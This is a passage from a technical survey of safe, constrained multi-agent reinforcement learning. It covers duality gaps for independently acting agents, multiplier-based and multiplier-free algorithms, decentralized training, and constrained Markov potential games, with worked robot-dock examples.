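#### What it saves in time

The practical benefit is speed. Zhao and colleagues measured how many simulation steps per second each method processed during training on the same graphics card. The table gives their results for a chain of connected ant robots whose joints they divided among two, four or eight agents. The last two columns convert these speeds into hours for a full run of ten million steps.

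| Agents | MACPO, steps per second | MAFOCOPS, steps per second | MACPO, hours | MAFOCOPS, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 232 | 253 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 135 | 193 | 20.6 | 14.4 |
| 8 | 73 | 115 | 38.1 | 24.2 |

Across the walking tasks, MAFOCOPS was between 9% and 58% faster than MACPO, with the largest gains for six or eight agents. Both methods slow down as the team grows because the agents update one after another. Memory use fell by up to 13 megabytes, a trivial amount for networks this small, and rose slightly in two of the two-agent tasks. Zhao and colleagues did not report the speed of MAPPO-Lagrangian, which also avoids second derivatives and may well be just as fast.

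## 2023 to 2024: Why Lagrange multipliers can fail for a team

MAPPO-Lagrangian searches for the policy that best trades off reward against costs weighted by given Lagrange multipliers, while the original problem is to find the best policy within the cost budgets. For a single agent, some choice of multipliers gives both problems the same best reward, but such multipliers may not exist for a team whose agents choose their actions independently.

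### Why pricing works for one agent

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a total reward of 60 at a cost of 40 if it always takes the fast route, and 30 at a cost of 10 if it always takes the slow one. Its cost limit is 25. Its best policy splits its discounted time equally between the two routes, which earns 45 at a cost of exactly 25. The table shows the Lagrangian $J-\lambda(J_C-25)$ for each route at three values of the multiplier $\lambda$.

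| Price $\lambda$ | Fast route | Slow route | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 60 |

A policy within budget never has a priced total below its reward, so each number in the last column is an upper limit on what the robot can earn within budget. The lowest limit is 45, which the robot can reach. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest limit and the best feasible reward:

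$$\Delta=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_{\pi}\big[J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big]-\max_{\pi:\,J_C(\pi)\le d}J(\pi).$$

Here it is zero, and for a single agent it is zero in general. To see why, describe a policy by its occupation measure $\nu(s,a)$, the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, for example

$$J=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,\nu(s,a).$$

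The shares must be nonnegative and add up to 1, and the share of time spent in each state must match how often the agent starts or arrives there. These conditions are all linear, so the average $\nu$ of two attainable occupation measures is also attainable. The policy that attains it takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\nu(s,a')$.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this. Because any average of two policies' results is attainable, the best reward as a function of the budget is a concave curve. A straight line can touch such a curve from above at any point, and the line's slope is the right multiplier. The proof needs bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly within every budget. The result holds almost unchanged for neural networks that can closely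 approximate any policy.

Both routes tie when the multiplier is 1, so even the correct multiplier doesn't determine how the robot should divide its time between them. A multiplier method may keep switching routes as the multiplier moves above and below 1, and meet the budget only on average over many updates. A single robot can convert that average into one policy, but this conversion can fail for a team.

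### What independent choices add

Chen, Huang and Zhou examined the team problem in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which some reference lists give under the title *On the Hardness of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The linear conditions still apply to the joint occupation measure $\nu(s,\mathbf a)$. A product policy adds another condition for every agent $m$:

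$$\nu(s,\mathbf a)\,\nu(s)=\nu(s,a^{m})\,\nu(s,\mathbf a^{-m}).$$

Here $\nu(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$, $\nu(s,a^m)$ is the share spent in $s with agent $m$ taking action $a^m$, and $\nu(s,\mathbf a^{-m})$ is the share spent in $s$ with its teammates taking actions $\mathbf a^{-m}$. Dividing both sides by $\nu(s)^2$ gives the product form of the joint policy.

The condition multiplies unknowns together, so it is quadratic. With two agents, two actions and one state, it reduces to

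$$\nu(0,0)\,\nu(1,1)=\nu(0,1)\,\nu(1,0).$$

A team that always plays (0,0) satisfies the equation because both sides are zero, and so does a team that always plays (1,1). The average of these two behaviors has $\nu(0,0)=\nu(1,1)=\tfrac12$, so the left side is ¼ and the right side is 0. Two independent agents cannot produce this average, so the set of attainable behaviors is not convex.

Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the problem with both budgets and the independence condition, though each is manageable alone. Without the independence condition, the constrained problem is a linear program. If there are no budgets, the team always has an optimal joint policy in which no agent randomizes, and such a policy satisfies the independence condition automatically.

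### A gap of three quarters

Their Example 1 has two agents, one state and $\gamma=\tfrac12$, so a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 2. The agents are like two robots that can lift a crate only together, at dock A (action 0) or dock B (action 1). Each dock has a safety score whose discounted total must not fall below a threshold of ⅛, whereas a cost must not rise above its threshold.

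| Actions | Reward | Score for dock A | Score for dock B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One at each dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both at B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the robots go to dock A with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the problem is

$$\max_{p,q}\ 2pq+2(1-p)(1-q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 2pq\ge\tfrac18,\quad 2(1-p)(1-q)\ge\tfrac18.$$

One best solution is $p=q=\tfrac14$. The robots then meet at A in 1/16 of the steps, which is just enough, and at B in 9/16, for a total reward of $2\times\tfrac{10}{16}=\tfrac54$. The mirror image, $p=q=\tfrac34$, is equally good.

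Now put prices $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ on falling short at each dock. The priced total is

$$2pq\,(1+\lambda_A)+2(1-p)(1-q)(1+\lambda_B)-\tfrac18(\lambda_A+\lambda_B).$$

This is linear in $p$ when $q$ is fixed, and linear in $q$ when $p$ is fixed, so the maximum is at a corner. The robots always meet at A or always meet at B, whichever has the larger multiplier, and the maximum is $2+2\max(\lambda_A,\lambda_B)-\tfrac18(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$. Its lowest value is 2, when both multipliers are zero, so the duality gap is $2-\tfrac54=\tfrac34$. The gap exists even though Slater's condition holds, since $p=q=\tfrac12$ makes both scores ½, well above the threshold.

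The number 2 is also the reward the robots would earn if both followed the same coin toss at every step. Chen and colleagues' proof explains why. For any fixed multipliers, the best joint policy needs no randomization, so independent agents do as well as coordinated ones. The lowest upper limit is therefore the same for both kinds of team, and a coordinated team can attain it because it is in effect a single agent. The duality gap equals the reward that the independent team loses because its agents cannot toss a shared coin.

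In Example 1 the scores depend on both robots' actions, whereas Gu and colleagues let each agent's cost depend only on the state and its own action. A gap can arise in their model too, as a variation derived here shows. The variation keeps the reward but replaces the scores with a cost of 1 for robot 1 whenever it is at B and a cost of 1 for robot 2 whenever it is at A. Each robot's budget allows this half of the time. If the robots share a coin flip, they can always meet, for a reward of 2. If they choose independently, they meet at most half the time, for an average reward of at most 1, so the gap is 1.

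Chen and colleagues' policies depend only on the current state. If the robots in Example 1 could also read a clock, they could meet at A on even steps and at B on odd ones. The scores would be 4/3 and 2/3, the reward would be 2, and there would be no gap. A clock cannot replace a coin flip if the team makes only one choice per episode, such as which dock to serve that day.

In *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023), Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues had already found that strong duality (a gap of zero) can fail in these games, and they called multiplier methods "potentially unsafe" there. In a potential game the agents may have different rewards, but a single function tracks what any one of them gains by changing its policy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a team with a shared reward is a special case.

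### What a multiplier method does with the gap

The method that Chen and colleagues analyze starts with all multipliers at zero. In each round it finds the best joint policy for the current multipliers, measures the safety scores, and raises the multiplier for any score below its threshold. On Example 1, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the multipliers, it runs as follows.

| Round | Price for A | Price for B | Robots go to | Score for A | Score for B |
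|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0125 | B | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0 | A | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0125 | B | 0 | 2 |

The pattern repeats forever. By Theorem 4 of the paper, every policy the method produces is infeasible, even with exact optimization and exact scores. A lower learning rate only makes the multipliers smaller, and the robots still switch docks every round.

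Theorem 2 covers the general case with $K$ safety scores. After $T$ rounds, the method outputs one of its $T$ policies at random. The expected reward falls short of the best feasible reward by at most an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. For the scores $V_k$ and thresholds $\xi_k$, the bound is

$$\sum_{k}\lambda^{\max}_k\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\ \xi_k-V_k)\big]\le\frac{22}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{K}{2T}\sum_k(\lambda_k^{\max})^2}+2\Delta,$$

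where $\lambda_k^{\max}$ is a cap on each price. The square root vanishes with more training, but the term $2\Delta$ remains.

This bound is somewhat too optimistic, according to a check derived here from the paper's own Example 1. In that example, $2\Delta$ is 1.5 and the theorem prescribes caps of at least 14.7. Every policy falls short by ⅛ at one dock, so the left side is at least $14.7/8\approx1.83$ however long training lasts. The error is in the last part of the proof, which compares the method's prices with a fixed set of alternative prices but then chooses a different set for each round. The argument works for the scores averaged over all rounds. In Example 1 those averages are about 1 for each dock, far above the threshold, although no single policy reaches the threshold at both docks.

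### Learning without multipliers

Chen and colleagues also propose an algorithm that has no prices, based on a single-agent method called CRPO. In each round it checks the safety scores in random order. If it finds one that is too far below its threshold, every agent updates its policy to raise that score. Otherwise every agent updates to raise the reward. The rule for agent $m$ is

$$\pi^m_{t+1}(a^m|s)\ \propto\ \pi^m_t(a^m|s)\,\exp\big(\alpha\,Q^m(s,a^m)\big),$$

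where $\alpha$ is the step size and $Q^m$ is the expected total of the chosen score or reward if the agent takes action $a^m$ now while its teammates act as before.

All agents update at the same time, so each one ignores what the others are changing. The advantage gap measures how much this can matter:

$$\zeta=\sup_{\pi,s,\mathbf a}\Big|A(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_m A^m(s,a^m)\Big|.$$

In Kuba and colleagues' decomposition, the agents' advantages sum exactly to the joint advantage because each agent's advantage accounts for the actions its predecessors have chosen. Here each $A^m$ instead averages over the teammates' current behavior. Suppose both robots always go to A. If both switched to B, they would still meet, so the joint advantage is 0. But each robot expects to lose 1 by switching, because it assumes the other stays at A. The individual advantages sum to −2, so the advantage gap is 2. The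 gap is zero only if each agent's action contributes separately to the total.

Theorem 3 of the paper bounds both the lost reward and the violation by the sum of a term that shrinks with training and a permanent term proportional to $\zeta/(1-\gamma)^2$. In Example 1, this ratio is 8 for the reward, but the reward cannot exceed 2, so the bound excludes nothing.

Chen and colleagues therefore analyzed the example separately. They proved that, with step sizes of at most 0.001 and a small safety margin, the algorithm eventually stays feasible and ends close to the best solution, $p=q=\tfrac14$. The proof covers only starting policies with $pq\ge0.06$. Feasibility requires $pq\ge0.0625$, so the robots start out feasible or very nearly so. In simulations from five starting policies, the algorithm was feasible after about 2,500 rounds each time.

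Example 2 reverses the outcome. The robots now earn a reward only when they meet at A, and a constraint on a single safety score requires them to meet, at either dock, at least 90% of the time. This problem is easy because always meeting at A earns the most reward and also satisfies the constraint. The multiplier method finds this policy in its first round, when the multiplier is still zero.

The algorithm without multipliers never reaches feasible policies if it starts with $p+q=1$. At $p=0.7$ and $q=0.3$, for instance, each robot moves toward the dock that the other prefers. The robots approach $p=q=\tfrac12$, where they meet half the time and neither can gain by changing its policy alone.

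Starting points with $p+q=1$ are rare, but they include the most natural one, where both robots choose between A and B with equal probability. Small changes from that point lead to very different results (derived here). From $p=q=0.55$, the robots settle on A and earn the full reward of 2. From $p=q=0.45$, they settle on B, which satisfies the requirement, and then try to raise the reward by going to A more often, but they can do so only until $p$ and $q$ reach about 0.053, where the total reward is about 0.006.

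### Strong duality with a shared coin

Around the time that Chen and colleagues proved that strong duality can fail for a team, Khan and Subramanian proved that it holds in the model they study in *A Strong Duality Result for Cooperative Decentralized Constrained POMDPs* (2023). Each agent in this model sees only part of the state and may remember its past observations and actions. The theorem requires finitely many actions, bounded constraint costs and an objective cost that is bounded below. If Slater's condition also holds, optimal Lagrange multipliers exist.

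The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of policies. Khan and Subramanian let the team draw its joint policy from one shared distribution before the episode starts. The agents then act separately, but they all use the same draw. This makes averages of attainable behaviors attainable again, as they are for a single agent.

Khan and Subramanian had first claimed strong duality even for agents that randomize independently, in two preprints from March and July 2023, *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* and *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*. The proof needs a way of averaging policies that keeps the agents independent and also makes the team's totals linear. Averaging each agent's policy separately achieves only independence, and averaging the joint policy achieves only linearity. In *On Equivalence Between Decentralized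 Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (2025), Khan and Subramanian write that strong duality may fail under independent randomization, and cite Chen and colleagues' Example 1. In a 2026 talk, Subramanian said that there is no duality gap if the agents mix their policies jointly, but that there may be one if they mix independently.

The abstract of a paper by Feng, Dorothy and Fu seems to contradict this by stating that Slater's condition ensures strong duality in potential games with a constraint on a cost that depends on everyone's actions. For independent agents without memory, this can't be true in general, even with a single constraint. Suppose two agents earn a reward of 1 when both play 0 and incur a cost of 1 unless both play 1, with a budget that allows the cost half of the time. They can earn the reward half of the time if they coordinate using a shared coin,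 but at most 8.6% of the time if they act independently (derived here). The theorem must therefore rely on correlated policies or on further conditions.

A shared coin is easy to provide. One agent can make the draw and tell the others, as Khan and Subramanian suggest, or all of them can load the same random seed before they start. The coin also makes the multiplier method's output usable. If the robots in Example 1 drew one of the method's policies together every morning, both docks would meet their thresholds on average. But on any given day one dock would get no service, which a designer may not accept even though the constraint allows it.

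### What the gap means for MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO

MAPPO-Lagrangian trains agents that act independently, so it has no protection against the gap. Unlike the method in Theorem 4, which finds the best joint policy for each choice of multipliers, it improves the policies in small clipped steps, but this also fails in Example 1 (derived here). At the best feasible policy, $p=q=\tfrac14$, a multiplier of 2 for dock A and 0 for dock B makes each robot indifferent between the docks. The penalized total there is 1.25, but it rises to 1.33 if both robots raise their probability of going to A by 0.1, or if both lower it by 0.1. Once one robot drifts in either direction, the other gains by following, so the team moves away from the best feasible policy even with the right multipliers, and even if the robots take turns updating.

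The duality gap is zero whenever some best joint policy within the budgets lets the agents act independently. Chen and colleagues' small examples don't show how often robot tasks lack such a policy. If MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeds a budget in a robot task, a badly chosen initial multiplier or a slow learning rate for the multiplier is at least as likely a cause as a duality gap.

Chen and colleagues list the 2021 paper by Gu and colleagues among the multiplier methods. That description fits MAPPO-Lagrangian but not the procedure behind MACPO's theorem, which never uses multipliers to move the team's constraints into the objective. MACPO, like CPO, does use multipliers to compute an agent's step, but it uses them to solve a small convex problem for that agent alone. Such a problem has no duality gap if some step satisfies the constraints with room to spare.

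The variation with separate costs shows that the two results can hold in the same game. It has a duality gap of 1 and only one state, so no robot's action affects another's later costs, and Theorem 4.4 holds in full. If robot 1 starts always at A and robot 2 always at B, the idealized procedure stays within both budgets in every round and never lowers the reward. The theorem does not guarantee that the team will reach the best feasible policy, and no independent policy can earn more than half of what the team would earn with a shared coin.

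## 2021 to 2025: Training with local information or without a coordinator

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian need a central program to train the critics and schedule the updates. A simulator can host such a program, but robots that learn while working or belong to different companies may have to do without one. Some researchers have replaced parts of it with messages between neighboring agents, and others have removed it almost entirely. Most of their theorems describe the final result of learning, whereas Theorem 4.4 was meant to cover every update.

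### Agreeing on a price with neighbors

Suppose three warehouse robots stand in a line, and only neighbors can exchange messages. The robots' average cost must not exceed 0.4 per step, and each robot knows only its own cost. Each robot starts with a Lagrange multiplier of 1 and adds its own cost minus 0.4 to it. Then, in every exchange, each robot moves its multiplier toward each neighbor's by a third of the difference.

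| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per step | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Multiplier after own update | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| After one exchange | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| After two exchanges | 1.23 | 1.1 | 0.97 | 1.1 |

A central program with access to all three costs would set the multiplier to $1+(0.5-0.4)=1.1$. The robots approach the same value, although no robot sends its cost to another.

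Safe Dec-PG, which Lu and colleagues published in 2021, also relies on agreement among neighbors. It alternates between improving the policies with the current Lagrange multipliers and adjusting the multipliers. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it the algorithm most closely related to MACPO, but its use of multipliers makes it more like MAPPO-Lagrangian. The agents agree on their policies as well, so the method suits only agents of the same kind. As Kuba and colleagues noted about shared parameters, identical policies may be unable to divide up the work. According to Alatur and colleagues, the proof shows convergence to a first-order stationary point, where no small change to the policies brings a first-order improvement. This is weaker than convergence to a constrained Nash equilibrium.

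In *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, Kahe and Kebriaei (2024) let each agent keep its own policy and require agreement only on the multipliers. Each agent observes the full state but only its own costs. They prove that the multipliers converge to a common value and that the algorithm settles at an equilibrium point. The proof assumes that every policy gives every action a nonzero probability, and that the team can eventually get from any state to any other. A robot that can fall over and never get up violates the second assumption. Kahe and Kebriaei also acknowledge that there may be a duality gap between the problem they solve and the original one.

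Their constraints limit the average over all agents, which is weaker than a budget for each. In the example above, robot 1 could keep its cost at 0.9 if the other two reduced theirs to 0.15.

Agents that share a budget may need to exchange multipliers, which takes little communication. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) studies agents that do not affect one another's movements but draw on a common resource. In its experiments, independent learners failed to find feasible policies because no agent could determine how much it should contribute to meeting the limit. The paper's method instead has neighbors agree on the multipliers.

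### Leaving out distant agents

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents, so policies and critics that use the full state become impractical for large teams. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) connects the agents in a network and lets each one communicate only with agents at most $\kappa$ links away. Each agent has its own objective and safety constraint, which may be based on expected total rewards or costs, or on more general goals such as exploring all states evenly.

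For ordinary totals, the exact gradient for agent $i$'s policy parameters $\theta_i$ is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\ln\pi^i(a^i|s)\cdot\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\big(Q^{j}_{r}(s,\mathbf a)+\mu_j\,Q^{j}_{g}(s,\mathbf a)\big)\Big],$$

where $Q_r^j$ and $Q_g^j$ are the expected totals of agent $j$'s reward and safety score, and $\mu_j$ is its multiplier. Because the sum includes every agent, robot 2 in the pallet example would pay for the trouble it causes robot 1 whenever robot 1's multiplier is positive. MACPO's updates have no such term.

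Computing this gradient exactly would take information from the whole network, so Ying and colleagues truncate it to the states and actions within $\kappa$ links of each agent. The policies also depend only on the states in this neighborhood. To do this, the method assumes that an agent's influence on another agent's next state falls exponentially with the number of links between them.

Ying and colleagues also bound what the policies lose by ignoring distant states. If this changes an agent's action probabilities by at most $c\phi^\kappa$ in total, with $\phi<1$, then the discounted time that the agent spends on each combination of state and action changes by at most

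$$\frac{n\,c\,\phi^\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in total. For ten agents with $c=1$, $\phi=\tfrac12$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is $100{,}000/2^\kappa$. The total change cannot exceed 200 anyway, so the bound excludes nothing until $\kappa=9$. If the ten agents form a line, nine links already span the whole team.

The algorithm reaches a first-order stationary point to accuracy $\epsilon$ with roughly $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ samples, apart from a truncation error that shrinks like $\phi_0^{2\kappa}$ for some $\phi_0<1$. More data cannot remove this error, but a larger neighborhood can reduce it.

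Whether influence fades with distance depends partly on the policies. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (2026) points out that the usual test assumes the worst possible actions, even if the policy never takes them. It proposes a test that separately measures how sensitive the environment is and how strongly the policy reacts to changes in the state. More systems pass this test, but the paper does not cover cost budgets.

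#### Scal-MAPPO-Lagrangian

*Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines $\kappa$-link neighborhoods with sequential updates. Its practical algorithm, Scal-MAPPO-Lagrangian, needs no value function for the full state, but the agents still update their policies in turn. For the underlying theoretical scheme, the paper states a guarantee that the joint policy improves and the safety constraints hold, given two assumptions about how influence fades with distance.

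The scheme's objective for each agent allows for two errors. The trust-region error comes from evaluating a new policy with old data, and the truncation error comes from leaving distant agents out of the advantage function. Shorter steps reduce the trust-region error much more than the truncation error (derived here). If an agent shifts its action probabilities by at most $\alpha$, the trust-region error shrinks in proportion to $\alpha^2$. If truncation distorts the advantage by at most $e$, and both the true and the truncated advantage average zero under the old policy, truncation can make the surrogate wrong by up to $2\alpha e/(1-\gamma)$. This bound shrinks only as fast as the predicted gain does, so shorter steps can't make up for a neighborhood that is too small.

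The cost guarantee may also have a source of error besides truncation. If the cost advantage covers only an agent's own action, as in Lemma 4.3, the pallet example is a counterexample here too, even when the two robots are direct neighbors and truncation leaves nothing out.

In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues report results on simulated robots from the family of tasks that Gu and colleagues introduced. With $\kappa\ge3$, Scal-MAPPO-Lagrangian improved considerably and came close to MAPPO-Lagrangian, or beat it, in some environments. In one task, four agents share control of a simulated ant's eight joints. If $\kappa$ counts links between agents, three links are enough to connect any two of the four agents, so the result is weak evidence that agents can ignore distant teammates.

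### Taking turns in a constrained potential game

Another line of work keeps the turns at first but allows costs that depend on everyone's actions. It concerns Markov potential games, in which a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy tracks what any agent gains by changing alone:

$$J_i(\hat\pi^i,\boldsymbol\pi^{-i})-J_i(\boldsymbol\pi)=\Phi(\hat\pi^i,\boldsymbol\pi^{-i})-\Phi(\boldsymbol\pi).$$

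Here $J_i$ is agent $i$'s own expected reward, $\hat\pi^i$ is its new policy, and $\boldsymbol\pi^{-i}$ is the other agents' policies. In a team with a shared reward, $\Phi$ is the team's expected reward.

Alatur and colleagues added cost budgets that all agents must respect together, and proposed a coordinate-ascent algorithm, CA-CMPG, for finding a constrained Nash equilibrium. It starts from a feasible joint policy and repeats the following steps:

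1. Each agent computes a nearly best response to its teammates' current policies, using only policies that keep every cost within budget.
2. The agents compare how much each would gain.
3. If the largest gain exceeds $\epsilon/2$, the agent with that gain adopts its new policy and the others keep theirs. Otherwise the algorithm stops.

While its teammates' policies are fixed, each agent solves an ordinary constrained single-agent problem. Each policy change raises $\Phi$ by more than $\epsilon/2$, so if $\Phi$ lies between 0 and $\Phi_{\max}$, the agents can make at most $2\Phi_{\max}/\epsilon$ changes. Every joint policy they adopt is feasible.

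This procedure handles the pallet example correctly. Robot 1's cost is nine times the probability that robot 2 leaves a pallet, and its budget is 1. Robot 2 must keep that cost within budget, so it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.111 and no further. The 2021 procedure exceeded 0.111 in its fourth round.

The theory covers games with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps, $H$. If the agents do not know the environment but can query a simulator in any state, they need on the order of $H^8/(\epsilon^3\zeta^2)$ samples, where $\zeta$ measures how far within the budgets a policy can stay. Without such a simulator, and with safe exploration, they need on the order of $H^{10}/(\epsilon^5c^2)$, where $c$ is at most $\zeta$. For 100 steps, $H^{10}$ is $10^{20}$, so the formulas show how the need for data grows but cannot be used to estimate practical training times.

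The algorithm also has to start from a feasible policy. With one constraint and a known environment, the agents can find such a policy by ignoring the reward and computing the joint policy with the lowest cost. At least one lowest-cost policy is deterministic, so independent agents can carry it out. With several constraints, finding a feasible policy may take a lot of computation.

A budget can also trap the team in a poor equilibrium (derived here). Suppose robot 1 starts at dock A and robot 2 at dock B, but each earns the team 1 per step only at the other dock. They may be at the same dock at most 1% of the time. Without this limit, the robots would switch docks one after the other, raising the reward from 0 to 2 per step. With the limit, robot 1 can go to dock B only 1% of the time. This uses up the budget, so robot 2 cannot move at all. The algorithm stops at a reward of 0.01 per step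 because the robots could do better only by switching together.

### Learning without turns or messages

Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, removed the need for agents to take turns. In their algorithm, iProxCMPG, each agent observes the state, its own action, its own reward and a cost shared by all agents, but not the others' actions or policies.

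Agents can learn independently here because a small change in agent $i$'s policy changes its own expected reward and $\Phi$ by the same amount. When all agents follow the gradients of their own rewards at the same time, the joint policy takes a gradient step on $\Phi$, although no agent knows what $\Phi$ is. The agents can lower a common cost in the same way.

#### The proximal step and the switch

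Written for rewards to be maximized, the algorithm's main update is

$$\boldsymbol\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\boldsymbol\pi}\ \Phi(\boldsymbol\pi)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\|\boldsymbol\pi-\boldsymbol\pi_t\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\boldsymbol\pi)+\frac{1}{2\eta}\|\boldsymbol\pi-\boldsymbol\pi_t\|^2+\beta\le d.$$

This is called a proximal step because it penalizes the squared distance from the old policy. With a small enough $\eta$, the penalty turns a problem that may have many local optima into one with a single optimum, which gradient steps can find. The same term in the constraint adds a safety margin that grows with the distance the policy moves, and $\beta$ adds a fixed margin.

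The agents solve each proximal step approximately by switching between raising reward and lowering cost. They run their current policies for a batch of episodes and estimate the common cost. If the estimate is at most $d-\beta$ plus a small tolerance, every agent takes a gradient step to raise its own reward. Otherwise, every agent takes one to lower the cost. Both kinds of gradient step include a pull back toward $\boldsymbol\pi_t$, and the tolerance shrinks as the procedure repeats. Since all agents observe the same costs, they switch at the same moment without exchanging messages.

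At the end, the agents choose one repetition at random from those in the second half that passed a test on the estimated cost, and continue from its policy. The proof requires all agents to choose the same repetition, so they need a common random seed or some equivalent, although they need no messages during training.

#### How much data it takes

To reach accuracy $\epsilon$, the algorithm needs about $\epsilon^{-2}$ proximal steps, each with $\epsilon^{-3}$ repetitions, and each repetition needs $\epsilon^{-2}$ episodes. The product is $\epsilon^{-7}$. Jordan and colleagues compare this with the best results they know of for related settings:

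| | Without a budget | With a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take turns | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | $\epsilon^{-5}$ |
| Agents learn independently | $\epsilon^{-5}$ | $\epsilon^{-7}$ |

Halving the error thus takes 128 times as much data for independent learners with a budget, and 32 times as much if they take turns. These are upper bounds, and Jordan and colleagues leave open whether better algorithms could narrow the differences.

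The guarantee is only that at least one of the policies reached during training is an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium in expectation. The algorithm returns the last policy, which may not be that one. The budget also holds only on average over the random choice of repetition. While solving a proximal step, the agents may try policies that exceed the budget, because they start lowering the cost only after an estimate is too high.

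#### What the theorem requires

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a separate probability for each action in each state, so it does not cover neural networks. The agents must also start strictly within the budget. A central program could find such a start by computing the joint policy with the lowest cost, but independent learners cannot, and Jordan and colleagues know of no general method for them to find a feasible start. The theorem also assumes a uniform version of Slater's condition, which requires that from any strictly feasible policy, the next proximal problem has a solution that satisfies the constraints by at least a fixed margin.

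All agents must also run the same algorithm, which Jordan and colleagues concede may amount to implicit coordination. If one agent kept raising its reward while the others were lowering the cost, their combined update would no longer correspond to a gradient step on the common cost.

The common cost is the biggest difference from the model of Gu and colleagues, in which each agent has its own cost and budget. In Jordan and colleagues' model, every agent must be able to tell whether the constraint holds. They write that their approach extends to several common costs with minor changes, so a team with individual budgets could fit the theory if every agent broadcast its costs, but this would reintroduce communication. Agents with different limits on the same cost can all adopt the strictest one, but they have to tell each other their limits.

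#### Factories and an energy market

Jordan and colleagues tested the algorithm on two small simulations. In the first, two, four or eight factories choose between clean production, which earns 2, and dirty production, which earns 4. If at least one factory chooses dirty production, the next state is polluted and every factory pays a tax of 4. A factory acting alone therefore has a reason to stay clean, but clean production also means low output. To guarantee a minimum output, each factory that produces cleanly adds a cost of 1, and the expected total cost is limited to 12. The factories converged to a constrained Nash equilibrium and approximately met the output requirement.

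The second simulation is a market in which small producers decide how many units of energy to sell, from zero to four, at five levels of demand. The cost is the total number of units supplied, with a budget of 16. The producers again converged and stayed within the budget on average. Both tests show that independent learners can meet a shared constraint, but the games had only a handful of states and actions, and there was no comparison with other methods.

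### Bringing the multiplier back

A year later, *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu, 2025) returned to Lagrange multipliers for the same kind of game. In each round, the algorithm searches for an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game without a budget, with rewards $r_i-\lambda c$, and then adjusts $\lambda$ according to the common cost. After $T$ rounds, it picks one of the policies at random. A variant gives later policies more weight. The algorithm does not need to start from a feasible policy.

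It needs a strong version of Slater's condition instead of a feasible start. Each agent alone must be able to bring the cost safely below the budget, whatever the others do. Two robots that must avoid meeting at a crossing satisfy this, because either can wait. The robots at the two docks do not, because if robot 2 spends half its time at each dock, they are at the same dock half the time, whatever robot 1 does. Feng and colleagues propose checking the condition by solving a two-player game for each agent, in which that agent tries to lower the cost and all the others together try to raise it.

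They derive strong duality from this condition and state that both the lost reward and the expected violation shrink to the order of $\epsilon+1/\sqrt T$. Neither result holds in general for agents that act independently (derived here). Suppose two agents receive a shared reward of 1 and a cost of 1 when both play 1, a reward of 0.5 at no cost when both play 0, and nothing otherwise. The cost budget is 0.5 per step. Either agent can prevent all costs by playing 0, so the condition holds. Independent agents can get a reward of at most about 0.54, by each playing 1 with a probability of 0.71. The Lagrangian dual's lowest upper bound is 0.75, at a multiplier of 0.5, so the duality gap is about 0.21. The proof treats the set of attainable behaviors as convex, but it is not convex for independent agents.

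The bound on violations fails in the same game. Suppose the algorithm always finds the better of the two equilibria. Both agents then play 1 while the multiplier is below 0.5, and 0 once it is higher. The multiplier rises to 0.5 and then moves back and forth across it. In the long run, half the policies have a cost of 1, twice the budget, so the average violation of a randomly drawn policy is 0.25. As in Chen and colleagues' bound, the error is that the proof compares the multipliers with an alternative that changes from round to round.

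Feng and colleagues put the total data requirement at $\epsilon^{-5}$ and say this matches that of Jordan and colleagues, whose own theorem gives $\epsilon^{-7}$. The lower figure relies on a turn-taking method to find the equilibrium in each round. An independent method could replace it, but the figure would then change.

### Independent PPO learners

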